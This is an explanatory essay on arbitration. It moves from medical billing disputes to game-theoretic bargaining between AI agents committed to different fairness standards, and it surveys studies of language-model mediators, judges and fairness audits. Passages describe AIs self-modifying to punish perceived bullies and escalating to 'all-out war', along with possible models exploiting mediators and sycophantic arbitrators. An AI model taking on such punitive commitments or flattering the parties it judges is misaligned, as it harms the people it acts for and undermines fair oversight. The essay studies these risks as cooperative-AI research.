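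Arbitrators differ from one another far more than those on the New Jersey panel seem to have. In the last quarter of 2025, Island Peer Review Organization ruled for providers in 99.4 percent of its cases, with a median award of 601 percent of the benchmark. Medical Evaluators of Texas ruled for providers in 54.5 percent, with a median of 159 percent. The firms that ruled for providers most often and gave the highest awards also received the most cases.

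The No Surprises Act lacks the safeguard of New Jersey's old selection system, in which both sides could strike out names. The provider gets the first choice of arbitration firm, and the firm earns a fee for each eligible dispute, so it has a financial reason to please the side that brings the cases. Hoadley and Watts treat the pattern as early evidence of this incentive. Part of the pattern could also arise if providers with unusually strong claims or high demands prefer particular firms.

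On 4 November 2026, regulators refused to recertify two of the 17 certified firms, Island Peer Review Organization and Network Medical Review Company, according to CPR's *Feds Drop a Pair of 'No Surprises' Arbitrators* (2026). *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that insurers welcomed the decision. Both firms said they could appeal. CMS said the firms had not met performance standards but gave no details. Favouring providers is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Network Medical Review sided with providers in 70.8 percent of its cases, less often than most firms.

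### What cheap filing does to the rule

Filing costs little compared with the likely award. Suppose that a provider wins 85 percent of its cases and receives 445 percent of the benchmark when it wins and 100 percent when it loses, and that the arbitrator charges $600. With a $115 administrative fee, the provider pays $205 in fees on average, so arbitration is worthwhile for any bill with a benchmark above about $70. In June 2026 the government cut the administrative fee to $15, which lowers that threshold to about $36. Staff time would raise both thresholds, but filing many bills together spreads the cost. Under the rules in force since November 2026, one dispute can cover up to 50 bills.

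Low filing fees explain the number of disputes better than the size of the awards, since a low fee gives an arbitrator no reason to choose the higher figure. They do affect the offers indirectly, by changing how much risk the parties will take. A police union that loses must live with the result for a year or two. But a company that files 10,000 similar disputes, each with an 85 percent chance of success, will almost certainly win between 84 and 86 percent of them if the results are independent. It can therefore ignore the risk in any one case and demand whatever brings in the most on average. In Armstrong's example, this doubled the demands. Large insurers can spread their losses in the same way, so neither side feels the pressure that Stevens thought would make them settle.

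Settling saves the two sides the cost of a hearing. That saving is the main thing left to create a contract zone, and the fee cut reduced it by $200 per dispute. In *Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* (2026), Duffy and White report that the government expects the lower fee to raise the number of disputes by about 30 percent, and other parts of the new rules to cut ineligible filings by half or more. Arbitrators found 19 percent of disputes ineligible in the second half of 2025, and someone had to check each of them. One mid-sized health plan says it has more than 400 people working only on these disputes.

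Duffy and White suggest higher fees, or fees that vary by tier, to reduce the number of disputes. Congress would have to authorise them, because current law lets the administrative fee cover only the cost of running the system. Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman who helped write the act, wants to end arbitration. His bill, introduced in October 2026, would require insurers to pay a set rate based on their median in-network prices for care from 2028. That would end the disputes by writing the insurers' standard of fairness into law, and the argument would then be about how to calculate the median.

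## Two AI agents committed to different standards of fairness

Police unions, baseball players and medical insurers bargain under a law or contract that provides an arbitrator if they cannot agree. Two AI agents, software systems that act for a person or company with little supervision, may have no such law or contract. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists legal settlements and shares of computing power among the things they might bargain over. Some of these agents could also commit to a standard of fairness more firmly than a union or a baseball club can.

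### How software can commit itself

Baseball's file-and-trial policy is a weak commitment, because a club can drop it at any time and lose only some credibility. A software agent could commit more firmly. It could show the other side the code it will use to bargain and prove that this code will run. It could delegate the negotiation to a separate program that follows a fixed rule, and give up the power to step in. Or its developer could train it to follow a standard and publish that standard so that auditors can check whether the agent follows it.

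Some of these methods are more trustworthy than others. Anyone can check a short program, but engineers cannot yet reliably predict what a large neural network will do by inspecting it. DiGiovanni lists the necessary tools among capabilities that AIs might develop, so strong commitments of this kind are mostly a future possibility.

A *fairness-conditioned commitment* is a commitment to accept deals that meet a stated standard of fairness and to refuse or punish the rest. It seems a sensible defence against exploitation, and it works well if everyone uses the same standard.

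### The commitment race

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, since resisting would only make things worse from that point on. Two such agents are like the drivers in a game of Chicken, who speed towards each other until one swerves. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

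In a *commitment race*, each side tries to commit before the other. Being first depends little on clock time, because a commitment influences only an agent that learns of it before settling its own plans. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns much about the other, which is also when it is most likely to commit to something foolish.

In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs think about game theory for a while, and each then modifies itself to severely punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war, though neither set out to exploit anybody.

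One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they may face pressure to commit before they are wise enough to foresee this and choose well. Another objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, that others could verify this more easily than a human promise, and that a powerful AI might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but they don't show how likely it is. Kokotajlo called his claims "weakly held" and was not certain that the problem was big.

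### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose agents A and B have to divide 100 units of computing power. A can use at most 60 units and B can use all 100. Each agent places equal value on every unit it can use, and if they do not agree, both get nothing.

The *Nash solution* is the division that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over having no deal. (It is different from a Nash equilibrium.) If A gets *x* units and B gets the rest, the product is *x* × (100 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 50. A's limit of 60 doesn't change this, so each gets 50.

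The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the best division that gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 60 units and B at most 100. If each gets a fraction *t* of its maximum, then 60*t* + 100*t* = 100, so *t* is 0.625. A gets 37.5 units and B gets 62.5.

Both agents have a reasonable argument. B can point out that an equal split gives A 83 percent of what it could use and B only half. A can answer that it isn't asking for more than 60 units, so its inability to use more should not count against it. According to *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), both solutions waste nothing, treat the two sides impartially and give the same result whatever scale measures each side's gains. They differ in that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lets options that nobody would choose affect the result, while the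 Nash solution ignores them.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, called such rules "arbitration schemes". Each rule turns the facts of a dispute into one settlement, as an impartial arbitrator might. In the terms used for police pay, each rule is a theory of the appropriate award, and the facts about compute do not determine which theory is right.

If A commits to accepting no less than its Nash share and B to accepting no less than its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 112.5 units. Both get nothing, although each would have preferred the other's division. Each also sees the other as the bully, because each is asking for 12.5 units more than the other's standard allows. If the commitments include punishment as well as refusal, both could end up with less than nothing.

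The two standards give the same result whenever the situation is symmetrical. If A could use all 100 units, both would give each agent 50. The agents could therefore make equal bargains for years before a case like this one showed that they had committed to different standards.

### Refusing some of the time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. In his view, a sensible agent sometimes accepts an unfair demand, but with a probability just low enough that the other agent does not benefit from making it.

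In the example, A thinks that B's fair share is 50. If B demands 62.5 and A accepts with probability *p*, B gets 62.5*p* on average, which is less than 50 when *p* is below 50/62.5, or 0.8. A therefore accepts slightly less than 80 percent of the time, so B would have done better on average by asking for 50. The table lists the acceptance probabilities that A must stay just below for various demands.

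| B's demand | A's chance of accepting | A's average | B's average | Average units lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 55 | 91% | 40.9 | 50 | 9.1 |
| 62.5 | 80% | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 75 | 67% | 16.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 | 50 | 44.4 |

At B's actual demand, the two agents lose an average of 20 units, whereas two rigid commitments would have lost all 100. The result also depends on who makes the demand. If A demands 50, B accepts just under 75 percent of the time because it thinks A deserves 37.5. Each agent then averages about 37.5 units, and about 25 are lost.

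The rule still requires a commitment from A. About one time in five, A has to turn down 37.5 units and get nothing. Refusing is a bad choice at that moment, and it is worthwhile only because B could foresee it. A also needs to know what the deal is worth to B, including whether B could get the same units elsewhere.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already suggested an approach without a gamble. An agent may accept less than it thinks fair, but only if the other side also gets less than what the agent considers that side's fair share. For example, A could accept a deal of 37 units for itself and 49 for B, leaving 14 unused, so that B gains nothing by insisting on its own standard. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that the player does not count as exploitation.

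A commenter on the 2013 post proposed taking the idea to its limit, giving each side what the *other* side's standard allows it. A would get 37.5 units and B 50, wasting only 12.5. This is better for A than the gamble and no worse for B. But A's standard would determine only B's share, so A could threaten to adopt a harsher standard without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by making A lose a little too. Both versions need B to settle for 50 or less, whereas the gamble still gives A something against an opponent that will never lower its demand.

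These schemes limit the damage from a disagreement, but they don't settle whose idea of fairness is right. If both agents are sincere, the loss of 20 units deters neither, and they will lose about as much the next time they meet. An agent can also adopt a standard because it benefits from it. Suppose A decides that fairness means giving each agent as much as it can use, starting with itself, which gives A 60 units and B 40. If B responds only to incentives, it will do best by offering A the 60. If B holds to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A will accept B's demand only 64 percent of the time, and the averages fall to 24 for A and 40 for B. Agents then race to commit to a standard instead of a demand. An outsider could not easily tell whether an agent's standard is sincere or convenient, and the agent itself may not know, if it is like people who read a case after learning which side they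 are on.

### Learning agents with different norms

In 2021 Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents meet with different ideas of a good outcome. Their agents were small neural networks and simpler programs that learned by trial and error. The setting was meant to resemble two companies training negotiating systems without consulting each other.

In one game, two players repeatedly chose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both chose Bach, the first got 4 points and the second got 1. If both chose Stravinsky, each got 2, and if they chose differently, both got nothing. Both choosing Bach gives the highest total, while both choosing Stravinsky gives the most to the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between the two gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which is the Nash solution. In the other game, played on a grid, two players got the highest total by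 stepping on a coin together, but this favoured one of them. A fairer arrangement let the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own. For comparison, the researchers also used two games with only one obvious way to cooperate, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers trained agents with two methods. In one, each agent accounted for how its own changes would affect what the other learned. In the other, a version of tit-for-tat, each agent learned to cooperate according to a chosen formula for a good outcome and switched to punishment when it detected cheating. They then paired agents that had not trained together.

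In the games with one cooperative outcome, these strangers usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they had the same formula and much worse when they had different ones. On the grid, the tit-for-tat agents mistook some of the other agent's actions for cheating and punished them, though that agent was only following a different impartial formula. This is the conflict between Kokotajlo's two AIs on a small scale.

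Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable formulas instead of one. These *norm-adaptive* agents punished only real cheating. When one detected that its partner was just following a different formula, it picked again from its own set. In the concert game, cooperation failed only if the two agents' sets had no formula in common. Cooperation also improved significantly on the grid, even when only one agent was adaptive.

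The drawback was that a flexible agent ended up following the formula preferred by any partner that would not compromise. In the compute example, if A accepts both standards and B accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky, they will always divide the units 37.5 to 62.5.

Stastny and colleagues also proved that some loss is unavoidable for agents that cannot be exploited. Suppose each standard is stable, meaning that neither agent gains by deviating when both follow it. An agent B that follows Kalai-Smorodinsky then never lets A get more than 37.5, whatever A does, because otherwise A would have a reason to deviate. Likewise, an agent A that follows the Nash solution never lets B get more than 50. When these two meet, they can get at most 87.5 units in total. The commenter's rule reaches this limit. Any A that regularly did better against partners with different standards would be exploitable.

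The proof is stronger evidence than the experiments. Each agent knew the other's exact payoffs, which real negotiators usually hide, and the researchers wrote the list of formulas and the switching rule by hand. They also discarded some training runs, such as those in which agents trained to maximize the total learned the equal outcome instead. On the grid, agents trained by the first method mostly reached fairly equal outcomes, so the groups that were supposed to differ hardly did.

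Later experiments have mostly used language models, which can argue about fairness in words:

- Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 study, had different models negotiate over items that each side valued differently, and measured how competitive and how fair they were.
- *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, although the others often rejected them. The language models were more cautious.
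- *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) has two agents allocate scarce hospital resources among patients, with one agent instructed to follow an ethical framework. Both have to justify their proposals in moral terms.

The hospital set-up comes closest to the future work that Stastny and colleagues suggested, in which agents would discuss which principle to use. But a model that follows a framework because of its prompt is not committed to it, since whoever runs the model can change the prompt. These studies are better evidence of how language models negotiate than of what happens when they cannot give up their standards of fairness.

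### Bargaining before and after the programs are fixed

In DiGiovanni's model, agents can make commitments more subtle than a fixed demand. Each agent eventually chooses a *program*, a procedure that uses information about the other agent's program to determine what to demand. For example, A's program might demand all 100 units if it can prove that B's program would accept this, and otherwise insist on at least 50.

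The model divides the interaction at a time *T*, the first moment when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. After *T* the programs bargain. Each reports its demands and what it will do if talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or fighting over it. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If both programs have locked in incompatible demands, each agent carries out its fallback.

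Before *T*, an agent can narrow the range of programs it might use in a way the other side can verify, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, and prepare, for instance by thinking longer. It might commit early to bargaining impartially, or hand its decisions to a successor that reasons in a certain way, and choose the exact program later. This weakens the pressure in Kokotajlo's race, because an agent can get some of the advantage of committing early without fixing a demand in ignorance.

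Programs that respond to each other can still clash, because B may prefer not to look at A's program before choosing its own. DiGiovanni explains why in a sequel, *Taboo “equilibrium”*. Suppose A's program demands 50 units from most opponents but 60 from one that looked first, because an opponent that looks is probably willing to adapt. B gets 40 for certain if it looks, and either 62.5 or nothing if it commits to demanding 62.5 without looking. B therefore does better on average by not looking if it thinks A's program is more than 64 percent likely to accept that demand. The same problem arises if B writes a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, since A's program can demand more from programs of that kind.

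DiGiovanni doesn't assume a Nash equilibrium, because to reach one the agents would need correct expectations about each other, and each has a reason to avoid the information that would correct its expectations. Their past behaviour may also be a poor guide, especially if the stakes were lower. He claims only that advanced reasoning does not rule out clashes, not that they are inevitable. The overconfidence that Neale and Bazerman found in human negotiators offers some support for his view.

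Dropping the equilibrium makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because it no longer predicts a particular outcome. The model also assumes that commitments are completely credible, that neither side has private information and that only two agents interact. It therefore doesn't explicitly account for reputation, although the purpose of file and trial in baseball is to build one. The model is more useful for identifying where bargaining can break down than for estimating how often it will.

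Commitments can also be partial. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested that each side could destroy whatever the other takes beyond its allowed share, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short. If A and B could do this to each other, they would end up with 25 and 37.5 units. Both would get more than nothing, but this wastes three times as much as the rule a commenter proposed on Yudkowsky's post.

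Another approach leaves the demands alone and changes what happens when they clash. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) presents a result about agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other. Each agent's program makes the demand it would have made anyway. If the demands clash, the programs renegotiate, but each does so only if the other would have made the same demand without the offer to renegotiate. An agent that raises its demand to exploit the offer therefore loses it. Each agent is guaranteed at least its least preferred deal and has its own reason to take part.

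In the compute example this guarantee is small. If every division that wastes nothing counts as a possible deal, A's least preferred deal gives it nothing, while B's gives it 40 units, because A cannot use more than 60. The guarantee matters more when the alternative is a war that would leave both agents worse off than having no deal. A July 2026 update to the article also softened its claims about how plausible the necessary assumptions are. Two agents that want a more even result could commit beforehand to let a third party choose between their demands if those demands conflict.

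## Third parties between language-model agents: what has been tested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which two language-model agents that cannot agree go to an arbitrator, under either the conventional or the final-offer rule. Studies of bargaining between models usually leave the two agents to themselves. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, covers 2,160 negotiations over supply contracts by nine models, with no third party. A few projects come closer:

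- *DRAssist* (2025) has a model read a structured summary of a dispute and name the stronger party, which is nearly what a final-offer arbitrator does. But the disputes already existed, so nobody could moderate a demand in expectation of the ruling, and Stevens's case for the rule depends on that.
- Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, built a program that recommends a division to two negotiators, much as a fact-finder does. Singh tested it on invented cases and records of human bargaining, so no negotiator had to decide whether to accept its advice.
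- *Agoran* (2025), a proposed marketplace for agents that run mobile networks, has a component called arbitration, but its job is to screen messages for abuse and collusion.

There is better evidence on parts of the problem, starting with whether agents will hand a decision to a third party at all.

### Mediators that play on the parties' behalf

Game theorists use the word "mediator" differently from labour negotiators. The mediator that Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2009 is a program to which any player may delegate its move. The program sees who has delegated and chooses moves for those players only. If the mediator is public, everyone knows in advance what it would do in every case.

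In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point whatever the other does. With a mediator, each player can also delegate the choice. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table shows player A's points.

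| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than the other choices, and it is better if B also delegates. Both players delegating is therefore an equilibrium. Both defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone gains nothing.

Unlike an arbitrator, a mediator of this kind hears no arguments, has no view of the appropriate award and cannot bind a player who stays out. It influences that player only through what it will do for the others. The players also know its plan, whereas in Farber's theory the parties settle partly because they are uncertain about the arbitrator.

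### CoopEval

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language models design mediators and then decide whether to use them. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player is tempted not to. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and the one who names the lower price takes $2 from the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common fund that benefits them all.

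Before a game with a mediator, every player wrote a plan for the mediator. Each player then approved as many plans as it liked. The plan with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random, and the players chose whether to delegate to the mediator.

Tewolde and colleagues compared this with three other arrangements. In the first, players met the same partner repeatedly. In the second, they met new partners and saw records of those partners' past play. In the third, they could propose and vote on a *contract*, a set of payments between players that depends on their moves. For example, if a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes a defector pay the other player 2 points, a player earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

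The researchers had every combination of models play each game three times, collecting more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows average welfare on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, with records | 0.23–0.32 | – |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
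| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Mediators raised welfare a great deal. With them, four of the six models scored between 0.76 and 0.87, but Qwen scored 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. Those two often failed to delegate to the winning plan. In some cases GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best move and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

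The models designed mediators reasonably well. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the mediator was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 percent of their designs. The rate was about a fifth lower in the other two games. One good design was often enough, since the players could vote for it.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those with above-average payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma shows why this switching helps with a mediator and hurts without one. If there is no mediator and a share *s* of the population cooperates while the rest defect, cooperators average 2*s* points and defectors average 3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s*. Defectors always earn one point more, so they spread. If a share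 *s* instead delegates to the mediator described above, delegators average 2*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + *s*, while defectors get 1 against everyone. Delegators then earn *s* points more, so their lead grows as they become more common.

The perfect score after selection therefore comes from a population made up mostly of models that use mediators well. The calculation held each model's behaviour fixed, so it does not cover a model that learns to exploit the arrangement. Newer models have come out since, and they could be better at using mediators or at getting around them.

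A more serious limit for disputes about fairness is that each game has one obvious cooperative outcome, so the players never had to argue about which cooperative outcome was fair. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can sustain any outcome that everyone prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. In the compute example, one equilibrium is for both agents to demand all 100 units and get nothing, since neither can gain by lowering its demand alone. Both agents prefer any division that gives each of them something. A mediator could therefore sustain the Nash division of 50 and 50 or the Kalai-Smorodinsky division of 37.5 and 62.5, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other.

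The disagreement would then move to the vote. Each agent would propose a mediator that applies that agent's own standard, and if each approved only its own plan, the winner would be chosen at random. If the losing agent still delegated, A would get 43.75 units and B 56.25 on average, with nothing wasted. But an agent with a fairness-conditioned commitment would not delegate after losing. Since one of the two plans must lose, two such agents would always end up with nothing.

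### Models as judges of disputed facts

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provide a large set of disputes with recorded outcomes that can be used to test how well a third party judges. On Polymarket, one of the biggest, anyone who proposes a result posts a bond, and others can challenge the proposal. If the challenge goes ahead, holders of the UMA project's tokens vote on the answer.

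In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models with web access to decide 259 disputed markets. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted as its decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official resolution in 90 percent of cases, Qwen Max in 89 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88 percent. Two versions of GPT-4o agreed in 78 and 71 percent.

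These figures may overstate how well the models did. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before the vote, but their searches may still have returned later reports. If most disputed markets resolved the same way, a model could also score well by leaning towards that answer.

A ruling can also match the voters' decision and still be wrong. In one market, people traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The voters decided "No", and some traders complained that the decision was subjective and that too few people controlled the vote.

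Even the suit dispute was easier than a dispute about fairness, because both sides had accepted the market's rules when they placed their bets. Their case resembled grievance arbitration, which interprets an agreed text. Two agents with different fairness claims have no such text, so their case is closer to interest arbitration. Most market disputes are also about whether an event happened, but no later event will show whether A should have received 50 units or 37.5. Unless both sides accept the reference answers, a score of 90 percent would measure only agreement with whoever wrote them.

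Models were much worse at predicting which markets would be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 549 markets that were later disputed and 549 that were not. Accuracy ranged from 40 to 57 percent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports, rather than from the wording of the rules. If the same holds for agreements between agents, they would have to name an arbitrator in every agreement, because they could not reliably tell in advance which ones would be disputed.

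The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" to human parties, although a person makes the final decision. It handles construction disputes between two parties that need no witnesses, and both sides must opt in, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) describes the process: the system summarises the case, the parties check the summary, and the system drafts an award that a human arbitrator revises and issues. The association considers the tool "not suitable" for more complex or subjective disputes, which would presumably exclude most disputes about fairness. It claims cost savings of 35 to 45 percent in early tests, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). But the tool had not issued an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's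 *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so that claim could not yet be checked against real cases. The same month the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a simulator that gives one party a non-binding forecast of a ruling. This could reduce the optimism that keeps people from settling, though a forecast based on one side's documents might also increase it.

### Rules that depend on the agents' reasoning

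A third party could check only that both agents follow an agreed procedure, without judging their claims. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a program that does this by blocking messages that break the rules of a bargaining or auction procedure. The program works with Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced for messages between agents. The standard governs how messages travel but does not address whether a negotiation ends efficiently or fairly.

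One study tested its method on two small Llama models from Meta. In one task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good at 2 points a unit and the other good at 1 point. Giving each agent the good it valued more produces 400 points in total, and splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. Pairs that agreed averaged between 75 and 84 percent of the maximum, so many deals were little better than an equal split.

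A fixed message format raised the share of pairs that reached a deal to 100 percent. Adding the checker made results vary less from trial to trial, mostly for the smaller model. It hardly changed the average quality of the deals, which rose from 76 to 78 percent of the maximum for one model and fell from 84 to 83 percent for the other.

The second task was a second-price auction among three agents that valued an item at 40, 65 and 90 points. In this format, a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays, so bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. As the highest-value bidder, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in one of 30. Its bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged about 89, which looks more like imprecision than an attempt to gain an advantage.

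The right bidder won every time with both models, so the results alone would not have shown the difference. Several proposed arbitration rules rely on similar reasoning. Zeng's amended final-offer rule, for example, rewards a party for moderating its demand, but only a party that works this out has a reason to moderate. A rule that brings the demands of perfectly rational agents closer together might have little effect on weaker models.

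Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a fair-division task, in which three agents had to share out five jobs. Only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. The agents had to agree on the same list within six rounds, which the researchers suspect was too hard for a small model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the agents think about fairness.

### Which standard a model applies

An arbitrator model would have to apply some standard of fairness, even if nobody told it which one. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) investigated which standard models choose by giving seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. In each question, four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the respondent learns what the items are worth to it and which ones it will get.

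Some divisions were *envy-free*, meaning that no pirate would prefer another's share. Others met only weaker standards, such as being *proportional*, meaning that each pirate got at least a quarter of the treasure's total value by its own valuation. People and models ranked these standards in the same order, but most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and the rest less often. People who could see every share accepted 86 percent of the divisions that met only these weaker standards, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted 19 percent.

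An agent that insisted on an envy-free division would refuse deals that the person it represents might gladly accept. For example, if four pirates all want the same diamond and nothing else, every division leaves three of them envious. The uniformity could still help, because two agents that share a strict standard would at least not clash over which one to use.

The fairness standard a model applied also depended on the question it was asked. Han and colleagues used one model to classify the written reasoning of three others. When a model saw only its own share and was asked whether it was acceptable, it judged by proportionality in at least 75 percent of cases. When it also saw the other shares and what they were worth to their owners, it mostly judged by envy-freeness. When asked whether it would like to swap shares with another pirate, it usually considered only its own gain, unless the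 division was already envy-free.

The person who words the question for an arbitrator model might therefore choose the standard of fairness without intending to. In the compute example, asking how to divide 100 units between two agents could lead the model to an equal split, while asking how well each agent's needs are met could lead it to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. This is a conjecture, because the models in the audit judged their own shares, and Han and colleagues leave impartial judgements to future work.

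Model judges have other known weaknesses. Training on human ratings tends to make models sycophantic, meaning that they agree with the views of the person they are talking to. Albayaydh and Zhao cite research that traces this partly to raters who prefer agreeable answers. A sycophantic arbitrator might favour whichever party pressed its view harder. Instructions may not remove a model's own leanings either. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, agents that were supposed to follow one ethical framework still showed a bias towards certain others. Some models are also inconsistent. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times in only 64 percent of the disputed prediction markets, compared with 96 percent for Qwen Max. But a model that answers consistently can still be biased.

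## A final-offer rule between the two committed agents

Agents A and B could agree in advance to let a third party choose between their demands. A can use at most 60 of the 100 units of computing power, has committed to the Nash solution and asks for 50. B can use all 100, has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and would leave A 37.5. The calculations below are an invented example.

Suppose each agent submits the division its own standard gives, and both obey the award. Either award distributes all 100 units in amounts the agents can use. If the arbitrator is equally likely to choose either offer, the agents face a lottery between two acceptable divisions instead of a total loss.

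| When the two standards clash | A's average | B's average | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A refuses B's demand about one time in five | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Each gets what the other's standard allows it | 37.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| An arbitrator chooses between the offers | 43.75 | 56.25 | 0 |

Both agents do better under the arbitrator than under any of the alternatives. The gamble is also mild. An agent that cares about proportional changes in its share, so that every doubling is worth the same, would value an even chance of 37.5 or 50 units about as much as a certain 43.3.

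A coin toss between the two standards would work just as well, but not if the agents could choose what to submit. A coin is as likely to pick an extreme offer as a modest one, so A would ask for all 60 units it can use and B would offer A nothing. On average, A would get 30 units and B 70. The agents have a reason to moderate their offers only if the arbitrator has its own view of what is fair.

### How predictable the arbitrator has to be

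Now suppose that the agents choose their offers freely and care only about their average share. Both expect the arbitrator's view of A's share to follow a normal distribution around 43.75, halfway between the two standards. The gap formula puts the offers 2.51 standard deviations apart.

| Standard deviation | A asks for | B would leave A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3 | 41.2 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 56.3 | 31.2 |

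With a standard deviation of 2, each agent gives up more than half of the distance between its own standard and the middle. With a standard deviation of 5, the best offers are the two standards, so the rule changes nothing. At 10, each agent does best by asking for more than is fair by its own standard. The rule therefore moderates demands only if the agents can predict the arbitrator to within about 5 units. With a less predictable arbitrator, an agent that sincerely kept to its standard would ask for less than its best offer and get slightly less on average. If B stayed at 37.5 and A moved from 50 to 56.3, A's average would rise from 43.75 to about 44.6.

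An agent also loses little by sticking to a standard when the arbitrator is predictable. With a standard deviation of 2, suppose A insists on asking for 50 and B adapts. B's best offer leaves A 40.3 units and wins about 76 percent of the time, so A averages 42.7. A loses about one unit by keeping to its principles, which gives it a weak incentive to abandon them but is far less than losing everything.

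These figures also depend on the arbitrator's average view being halfway between the standards. If the arbitrator leaned towards the Nash solution, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, A would ask for 56.3, which is more than the Nash solution, A's own standard, would give it.

The case for arbitration rests on four assumptions: both agents submit to the arbitrator before committing to anything else, someone enforces the award, the arbitrator's standard does not depend on the parties' claims, and the agents can agree on an arbitrator.

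### Submitting before other commitments

An agent's commitment has to allow it to accept the arbitrator's award. If B has already bound itself to accept no fewer than 62.5 units under any circumstances, it will refuse an award of 50, so only its own offer can take effect. A could instead commit to accepting no less than 50 in negotiation, but any award from an arbitrator chosen by a stated procedure. B needs a similar exception, and both need it before the race to commit has bound either of them. The race discourages such exceptions, because an agent that commits early and without them gets its full demand from any opponent that adapts.

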